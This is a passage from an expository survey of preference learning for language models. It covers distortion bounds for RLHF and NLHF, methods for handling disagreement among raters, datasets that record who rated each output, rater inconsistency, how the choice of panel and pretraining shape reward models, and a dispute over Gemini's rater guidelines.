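A developer may accept some odd rankings if the model serves people well on average. An output's *utility* is how much it is worth to a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks outputs by their average utility if hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random noise to every output. It fails to do this when a few people care far more than everyone else.

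Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot used mostly by people from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families, so tuning makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant wastes the time of the richer 80%, lowering each one's utility by one unit, and raises the utility of each of the others by 20 units. Mentioning it then raises utility by an average of 3.2 units per user, but loses 80% of comparisons. The comparisons don't record how much each person stood to gain or lose. The researchers prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a rule that gives extreme preferences less weight has some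 advantages.

Gölz and colleagues worked out how large the loss can get. They give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a sharpness *s* that sets how reliably the user picks the more valuable output. (They write *s* as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty for straying.) They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the best possible average utility.

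If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

When s is 5, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. So no method can guarantee users more than about 39% of the best possible average, even with unlimited users. This limit exists because nobody can choose an output more than 100% of the time. Someone who cares ten times as much about an answer as another person can't always choose it ten times as often, so a small group with a lot at stake can look the same as a large group with almost nothing at stake.

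Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that figure, or about 6.4 when s is 5. When the tuned model has to stay close to the starting model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which raters mostly compare outputs against one that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the two likely outputs. A developer could avoid this failure by having raters compare outputs that the model does produce, though nobody has yet established how bad the worst case is under that condition.

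An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of giving each output a reward. In the three-reply example, it would choose x. NLHF does as well as the formula allows, with or without the limit on straying.

These figures describe worst cases and don't estimate how much the users of any real chatbot lose. They also concern the average user, so a model can have low distortion while serving some groups badly. If the only choice is between joking and not joking, and there is no limit on straying, NLHF follows the majority of comparisons, as RLHF does.

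### Repairs and their costs

The least disruptive repair is to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each output a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used for each comparison. By the reward model's own estimate, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in reward when it was trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% when it was trained on both, so the method detected that something was missing from the mixed data.

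To handle disagreement among raters, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that scores each output near the bottom of its range. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32% without the cautious rule and 13% with it, and the rule caused no further loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The drawback is that a few strong objections can give a low score to an output that most people want. That may be reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but it is harder to justify for jokes or political arguments.

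Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adjust the training instead, so that the reward model has to score two outputs further apart when people would agree on which is better. The original reward model's predictions had a correlation with people's estimates of how a group would split of 0.80 for prompts with one right answer, but only 0.57 for prompts with several. The adjustment raised the lower figure to 0.63. This is a small gain on a test of 150 examples, and the information about disagreement came from a language model simulating ten raters.

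To prevent preference collapse, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for straying from the starting model with a term that rewards variety, so that the tuned model produces each answer in proportion to the reward model's preferences. Without restrictions, this term made OPT-1.3B's text close to gibberish, so they applied it only to responses that had a reasonable probability under the starting model. This brought the two test models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, on the researchers' own measure. Matching preferences in proportion makes sense for a question such as what to cook tonight. But if 30% of a panel prefers an answer that contains a popular mistake, a model that matches the panel will make the mistake about 30% of the time, much as a pretrained model would.

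MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, gives each group of raters its own reward model. It finds the groups much as k-means sorts articles: it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats. This requires several comparisons from each rater, a record of who made them, and a decision about how many groups to look for. To tune a single model for everybody, MaxMin-RLHF improves it at each step for whichever group's reward model currently scores its answers lowest.

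In one test, GPT-4 judged how often the tuned model beat the starting model by each group's standards. Standard RLHF with a ten-to-one panel won 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time for the majority and 60% for the minority. The majority therefore did no worse with MaxMin-RLHF, but the test used only fifty prompts, and the groups' tastes may have been easy to reconcile.

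When tastes conflict directly, the worst-off rule's result depends on where the developer sets zero for each group's rewards, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. In the joke example, A's comparisons give x a reward 0.41 higher than y, and B's give it a reward 2.94 lower. Suppose the developer ignores the penalty for straying and sets y's reward to zero for both groups. Any joking then puts B below zero, so under the rule the model never jokes. If the developer sets x's reward to zero instead, leaving out the joke puts A below zero, so the model always jokes. If the developer centres each group's rewards on zero, the model jokes half the time. The raters' choices are identical in all three cases. To decide who is worst off, the developer has to compare how satisfied different groups are, and choices between pairs of outputs don't show this. The rule also ignores a group's size,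 so a very small group that is hard to please can determine the model's behaviour for everyone.

The newest proposal, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), extends NLHF to produce different outputs for different groups, so that A could get the joke and B the plain reply. The method gives every group the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, even when people belong to several groups. It compares each group's result with the best that the group could have got from one fixed mixture of outputs, so it does not need to compare satisfaction between groups. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite output, and the limit on straying allows the model to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

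In a test of the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under NLHF, or roughly 93% of the best possible result instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among everything a chatbot could write. The method also requires information about which groups each person belongs to, both during training and whenever that person uses the model. The developer has to list the groups in advance, and the guarantee covers only those groups, so someone still has to decide who ought to be represented.

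## How much do people differ when they judge the same output?

A developer that wants to balance its panel between groups first has to find out which groups judge outputs differently. Most rating data doesn't help much, because usually only three to five people rate each item. A few datasets have many more ratings per item and record who gave each one. They show real differences between groups, but people within every group also disagree widely, and some raters contradict their own ratings.

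### Three datasets that record the rater

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people judge conversations in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. In the other part, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

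*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reprints one of these conversations. A user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to say whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. One rater might find it harmless, while another might find it cold or manipulative.

For the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A rating counted as unsafe if it had even one "yes". By this rule, 33% of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure. The rule also magnifies small errors. A careless rater with a 2.5% chance of wrongly ticking "yes" on each question would call a third of all conversations unsafe by accident.

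The paper's comparison of ethnic groups mostly concerns how much the members of each group agreed with each other. Latine raters agreed most by one statistic and white raters by two others, so no group was clearly the most united. The split between the raters and Google's safety experts was clearer. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert had said "unsafe" and the majority "safe".

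DICES has fewer than 26 people in each ethnic group, too few to show what Black or Asian Americans in general think. If researchers also divide the raters into three age bands, a typical subgroup has fewer than ten people. The conversations are also unusual because users were trying to provoke bad responses.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, then scored the replies of 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations. Groups tended to raise different topics, and the ranking of the models varied between regions.

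PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the data more realistic than a fixed set of conversations but makes groups harder to compare. If older people give lower scores and also ask more about politics, the lower scores could be due to age or topic. An average of 20 people per country is also too few to describe most of the countries, and the conversations were in English.

The third dataset, Community Alignment, addresses a different problem. Raters can't show that they want different things if the replies they choose between are all much the same. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. So they had models produce deliberately varied replies, and collected almost 200,000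 comparisons of them from people in the five countries. The variety makes differences in values easier to detect, but it also means that the data probably overstate how much people would disagree about two ordinary replies. The dataset also covers only five countries, which leaves out most of the world.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues found the same lack of variety in advice about personal dilemmas (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). Even where people split evenly between two courses of action, each of the 25 language models tested recommended the same one in more than 91% of its repeated answers, on average.

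### Why a group average says little about a person

Two lines of research on raters' demographics seem to contradict each other. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found that raters' backgrounds, including their education, made a significant difference to their judgements on tasks such as rating how offensive or polite a text was. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race.

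In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tried to predict how individual raters would judge toxic comments. Adding the raters' demographic details did not significantly improve their model's predictions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models on raters' demographic profiles across five tasks. Predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned how particular raters tended to judge. The models learned little about how demographics relate to judgement.

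Two groups can differ reliably in how they judge a reply even when group membership barely helps predict one person's judgment. Suppose 40% of group A and 30% of group B call a reply unsafe. With 1,000 people from each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But "safe" is the best guess for any one person in either group, so knowing the group doesn't improve the guess. Group membership accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the answers. Two random members of A disagree 48% of the time, slightly more often than a member of A and a member of B, who disagree 46% of the time.

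The ten-point gap still matters to a developer because a panel drawn only from A would call the reply unsafe a third more often than one drawn only from B, and tuning can turn a modest difference in ratings into a large difference in the model's behaviour. Demographic categories can therefore be useful for choosing a panel even when they barely help predict how an individual member will rate a reply.

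Taubenfeld and colleagues found hardly any difference between group averages. They had 550 people choose between two actions in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. Raters chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, whether they were in the US, England or elsewhere. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Across the four traits studied, the widest gap between any two large groups was six percentage points, on empathy, between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45 to 54.

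This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the researchers averaged these rates over thousands of dilemmas. Young people could be more willing than older people to confront a boss but less willing to confront a parent, and these differences would cancel out in the average. Nearly all the raters lived in the US or the UK. They were also judging what a person should do, and people may disagree differently about that than about the quality of a chatbot's reply.

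Evidence on how much people differ when they judge image safety is mixed. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4, with separate ratings for how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Group | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
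| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The gap between Black and white raters is half as large when they judge harm to others as when they judge harm to themselves, and the gap between women and men shrinks even more. A developer's estimate of how much the groups disagree would therefore depend on which question it asked. The patterns hardly changed when the researchers left out images related to gender or race, so raters weren't simply reacting to pictures of people like themselves.

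On one image, whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater said "safe" and everyone else said "unsafe". This split ran in the opposite direction to the averages in the table. But each image had only about 32 raters, perhaps six of them Black, and the researchers picked this example out of 1,000 images. Such cases are a reason for developers to examine disagreement item by item, but they don't show how often groups split so cleanly.

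### When one person gives two answers

People also judge the same output differently at different times. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no stable preference. It starts from a finding from the 1960s, when political scientists asked people the same political questions months apart and found that the two sets of answers were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

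The researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What it means | One rater's scores for the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
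| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

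A constructed preference still contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if somebody picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would respond to artefacts by fixing the task or screening the raters.

The 44 cases don't show how common each kind is, because the search found only inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classed all the inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. Some of those scores may have had better reasons. One rater gave the same "You're welcome" message 100 and then 50, which could reflect the quality of the advice that came before it. PRISM's participants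 also saw replies from several models together, so a greeting could score lower next to a better one.

The paper's estimates of how often PRISM's raters were inconsistent vary widely. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, which a consistent person could easily score differently.

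To test the effect of wording, the researchers searched PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for the reactor prompts fell from 80 to 65, but the averages for the other two pairs barely moved. So rewording sometimes shifted ratings in a shared direction and sometimes only made individuals less predictable. Because there were only three pairs, and one researcher decided what counted as equivalent, the exact rate doesn't mean much.

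Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. Raters counted as inconsistent if their scores varied widely within a theme such as privacy or self-harm. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

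The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can change many safety labels, but not that the new labels are better. A rater's scores don't vary at all if they give every prompt about privacy 100, but vary a lot if they carefully separate mild requests from dangerous ones. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the researchers measured consistency. They say nobody has yet established whether filtering like this produces a better reward model.

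They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting from a group thought to be more reliable.

### Stress and instructions

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove errors that many raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress could cause such errors. They hypothesize that distressed raters prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation, and that a model trained on their choices learns to offer it too.

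Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. That raises the share of all comparisons in which the comforting reply is chosen by three points, say from 50% to 53%, however many ratings the developer collects. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, tuning it with the weak penalty from the earlier joke example (β of 0.1) would raise its chance of giving the comforting reply to about 77%.

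Shared working conditions also make a large panel less informative. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings of people in the same group. Their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative. The documented evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have found the effect in preference data. Their hypothesis can be tested. If it is right, a rater's preferences should drift during a session as the rater reads more disturbing material, and the drift should remain after researchers control for changes in topic, model and rubric. If the drift disappears with those controls, the hypothesis loses most of its support.

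Instructions can also move all the raters together, since everyone on a project usually gets the same ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines affect which images raters flag and the moral reasoning behind their decisions. But their study did not compare different guidelines, so it can't isolate that effect. Its evidence fits better with raters going beyond their instructions. A language model that the researchers used to detect moral language found none in the task instructions, but found some in 24.4% of raters' comments. (In a test on other text, this detector missed more than half of the examples in every moral category, so the percentage is rough.)

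The instructions told raters to concentrate on the image, but many also commented on whether the prompt was offensive. Some treated a distorted face as a technical fault, while others saw it as a sign of pain. These raters could have had the same values and still given different ratings.

### Telling values, readings and noise apart

A single rating can't show why two people disagree. Developers can learn more by asking the same person again, and by changing the question.

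| Source of disagreement | Same person, same question, later | After a clearer question |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting values | Answer stays the same | Disagreement remains |
| Different readings of the question | Answer stays the same | Disagreement shrinks |
| Noise | Answer changes unpredictably | Little change, unless confusion caused the noise |
| Rater's momentary state | Answer changes with working conditions | Little change |

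Asking raters the same question twice also shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Suppose two raters disagree about a reply 46% of the time, and one rater asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The 26-point difference, which is 57% of the total disagreement, comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from inconsistency within each person. The repeats have to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer, or the raters will look more consistent than they are.

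The stable part of the disagreement still mixes differences in values with differences in how people interpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, as will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To distinguish values from interpretations, researchers can interview raters about how they understood the question, or split it into parts. For example, they could ask separately about harm to oneself and harm to others, or ask for separate ratings of the prompt and the image.

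A clearer question can also make a conflict over values look like a misunderstanding. If new guidelines say that insults don't count as harm, raters may start agreeing because the developer has decided the question for them. Developers can check for this by asking raters both to apply the new definition and to say whether they think it is right. If many raters apply the definition but think it is wrong, there is still a disagreement about values that the ratings no longer show.

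## Does a different panel of raters produce a different model?

The most direct test is to train copies of one model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. Ali and colleagues did this with seven models. The copies differed, but the choice of raters affected toxicity less than some technical choices, such as how the researchers combined the ratings. Many of the biases that people blame on raters may instead have already been in the pretrained model.

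### An experiment with contrasting panels

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Each person read five prompts with a model's response to each, and rated the responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 for each quality, covering 1,761 prompt-response pairs with about three raters per pair.

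All the prompts were about gender. One asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. To get a wide range of responses, the researchers used a model with no safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

In about 85% of cases, the raters of a response did not all give it the same score. Some groups also differed on average:

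| Quality | Groups compared | Odds of a higher rating | If 50% of the second group agreed, share of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 18% lower | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 21% lower | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 27% higher | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | 44% higher | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 28% higher | 56% |
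| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | 58% higher | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | 41% lower | 37% |

The last column is there because the paper reports changes in odds as if they were changes in ratings. An 18% drop in odds takes 50% to about 45%, a smaller gap than "18% less toxic" suggests. The abstract also gives conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

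### What changed after tuning

For each contrast, the researchers used DPO to tune two copies of a model, one on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each response as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

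| Raters | Compared with | Average difference across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Women | Men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |

A difference of 0.049 means that about five more responses in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Each effect appeared only in the quality that the group had rated. For example, switching from men's to women's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

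Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. Tuning on everybody's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083 over the untuned models, so the choice between liberal and conservative raters mattered more than half as much as the tuning itself. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings, so tuning on either sex's ratings alone would probably have achieved most of that reduction. Women and men differed much less here than the two groups in the earlier joke example, who preferred opposite replies.

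Conservative and Black participants rated responses higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. A group that rates most responses highly may give the training less information about which ones are better. Or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the final outputs, may have applied standards closer to those of the liberal and White participants. If Black participants had scored those outputs, the model trained on their ratings might have scored higher. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but that can't show which group's standards its scores reflect. So the experiment is evidence that the panels produced different models, but much weaker evidence about which panel produced the better one.

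The result is also less well replicated than the seven models suggest, because all seven used the same ratings. The researchers repeated the training seven times but recruited each panel only once. The sample included 138 Black participants, who gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The comparison with White participants used equal numbers from each group, so it had at most 690 ratings per group, spread over 1,761 responses. Participants saw responses at random, so most of the responses that one group rated probably had no rating from the other. Some of the 0.046 difference could therefore come from which responses each group happened to see. Training two models on ratings from random halves of the same group would show how large a difference to expect by chance, but the experiment didn't include this comparison.

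All seven models were "uncensored" versions, which tend not to refuse requests, so they probably had more toxicity to remove than a commercial chatbot would. Two of them scored no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the same panels would produce different answers about tax or cooking.

### Combining the ratings

Ali and colleagues also kept the panel fixed and changed how they combined its toxicity ratings. This time the training sets differed in size. The table's figure for unanimous ratings is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

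| Rule | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | Roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also used about three times as many labels, but that can't account for most of the gap, because averaging used exactly as many labels as majority voting and did almost as well as keeping every rating. The amount of data may well account for the poor result with unanimous ratings, where the models had perhaps a twentieth of the data.

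The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The averaging result makes it hard to agree without reservation, because an average keeps no record of disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, as do two ratings of 3. Averaging does give every rater some influence, which majority voting on such small panels often doesn't. If three people give ratings of 1, 2 and 5, no rating is the most common, and the researchers broke such ties at random. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie. Majority voting must often have meant picking one rater's answer, which would explain why it did hardly better than using the first rater's. It might have done much better with thirty raters per response.

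The rating scale and training method also affected the results. Converting the five-point ratings to agree or disagree, and dropping the neutral ones, made the reduction in toxicity 0.044 smaller, slightly more than the difference between women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. A developer could therefore lose more through the rating scale or training method than it gained by balancing the panel.

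### Whose opinions existing reward models match

Few developers publish experiments like this, so some researchers study finished reward models instead. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models from five projects. In part of the test, each model scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages, giving higher-scoring answers larger shares, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A match score of 1 means that the two sets of percentages are identical.

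How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was. On questions built from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But on the American surveys, the seven reward models tended to match the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91), much less so for ethnic groups (0.3), and not at all for citizenship (0.05). The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the reward models to favour a particular group's views did not remove the biases.

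The conversion to percentages makes these results hard to interpret. If a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, each converts to about 50%, which resembles the responses of any group evenly split on the question. A reward model that scores most answers about equally could therefore appear to match the most divided groups. Even if the pattern is real, the audit can't show what caused it. The five projects may have used similar raters, overlapping preference data or language models pretrained on similar text.

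Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, avoided part of this problem by training their own reward models on PRISM and on English data from Community Alignment. They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets, so they could measure how much better the model predicted a choice when it had trained on that choice than when it hadn't. A large improvement means that the model had memorised the choice, because it couldn't work it out from other people's choices.

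In Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people's English was no worse than other raters', and they asked about similar topics. However, almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people, so something else about that round could explain the gap. Elle's reward models matched less educated people best, but that finding concerns answers to survey questions, while Community Alignment's concerns choices between a chatbot's replies, so the two may not conflict.

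In PRISM, the best predictor of a reward model's performance was which chatbot had written each reply. The reward models learned the style of the chatbots that people usually liked. They did badly when somebody preferred a reply from an unpopular chatbot, especially if that choice was not in the training data. A rater with unusual tastes can therefore be on the panel and still have little effect on how the reward model scores new replies.

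A reward model can also disagree with the raters it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Its agreement with the raters rose from 57% to 74%, but the trained model scored the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the comparisons. In 8% of the comparisons, the model agreed with the raters before training but disagreed afterwards.

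Some of that resistance may be desirable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these raters only about 63% of the time. When the reward model disagreed with the human rater both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater in 34% of cases, compared with 86% when the reward model agreed with the rater both times. The raters may have made mistakes that both AI systems avoided. Or both systems may have applied a standard of helpfulness that the raters did not share, in which case the training partly overrode the panel's judgments.

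Some preferences are also common enough that most panels would teach them to a model. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that preference tuning strengthened traits that people reward, and that tuned models' first replies were on average 71 characters longer than untuned models'. If nearly everyone on two panels likes slightly longer answers, the models trained on each panel's ratings will both learn to write them.

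### The model before the raters

Like the model being tuned, the reward model usually starts as an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that original model's influence remains in the reward model.

The researchers had ten leading reward models, each built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored "Freedom" highest. The new study found a wider pattern in which Gemma-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, and Llama-based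 ones to words about individual achievement and choice. The underlying language models' probabilities for those words differed in the same way, even before any instruction training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only with about 100,000 comparisons or more, nearly twenty times the number of toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 comparisons.

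Christian and colleagues also tried two preference datasets with no comparisons in common, and the choice between them made little difference to the gap. This is the strongest evidence here that changing the evaluators may leave a bias in place. But the researchers did not choose the datasets to compare different kinds of raters, and a panel that cared strongly about freedom or family might have moved the scores further. The tests also mostly used single-word answers, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" in answer to a vague question doesn't show how a chatbot will advise a user who is thinking of moving away from their parents.

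*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim on weaker evidence. The researchers had four small Llama and Qwen models label online posts for offensiveness, hate speech and similar problems. They built a profile of each model from the cases where it chose a label that no human rater had chosen, then compared it with profiles of individual raters. For each of the ten largest demographic groups, they calculated the share of members who were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. If group membership made no difference, that share would be about 25%.

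Using profiles from three of their four datasets, Lai and colleagues found that men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were always the least similar group, at about 21% to 22%. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar, at 28% or 29%. The results were nearly identical for all four models, so the researchers suspect a shared cause in the pretraining data. The young African men were also the largest of the ten groups, and the researchers argue that recruiting more raters from a group won't be enough to bring models closer to its views.

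That argument doesn't follow from the experiment. The researchers didn't train any model on these people's ratings, so the number of African raters in the dataset could not have affected the models. All four models had also already been through instruction training, so a shared bias could have come from that or from pretraining. The gap is also small. In a group of 169 men, the difference between 25% and 21.5% is about six people. When Lai and colleagues built the profiles from the dataset that these men had rated, the men were the least similar group for only two of the four models. For the larger Llama model, they were more similar than average, at 27%.

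Both pretraining and the choice of panel can influence a model. Ali and colleagues found that the effects of the panel were consistent across seven different starting models, as one would expect if raters push each model in a similar direction from wherever it starts. To compare the two influences, researchers could tune each of two starting models separately on ratings from two contrasting panels, then have members of both panels judge the four resulting models. If the starting model made more difference than the panel, a developer worried about whose values its chatbot reflects would have to consider which pretrained model it uses as well as which raters it recruits.

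## When do experts judge better than lay raters?

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting Gemini's raters, who were contractors at GlobalLogic, skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. Under the old guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could have skipped a niche question about cardiology. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the background. One of them objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing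 the prompt to someone better.

Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. Raters can judge style and format without specialist knowledge, so this is a fair defence of some of the ratings. But Google didn't say in its statement how it treats ratings that carry the note. If it averages them with the other ratings, a well-formatted wrong answer could score well.

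Whether a developer needs an expert depends on what the rater has to decide. To check a fact, a proof or a program, a rater has to know enough to tell whether it is correct. To judge whether advice suits a particular case, a rater also has to notice what the advice leaves out. On whether something is offensive or desirable, an expert may know more about its meaning or likely effects, but this doesn't make the expert's values more correct than anyone else's.

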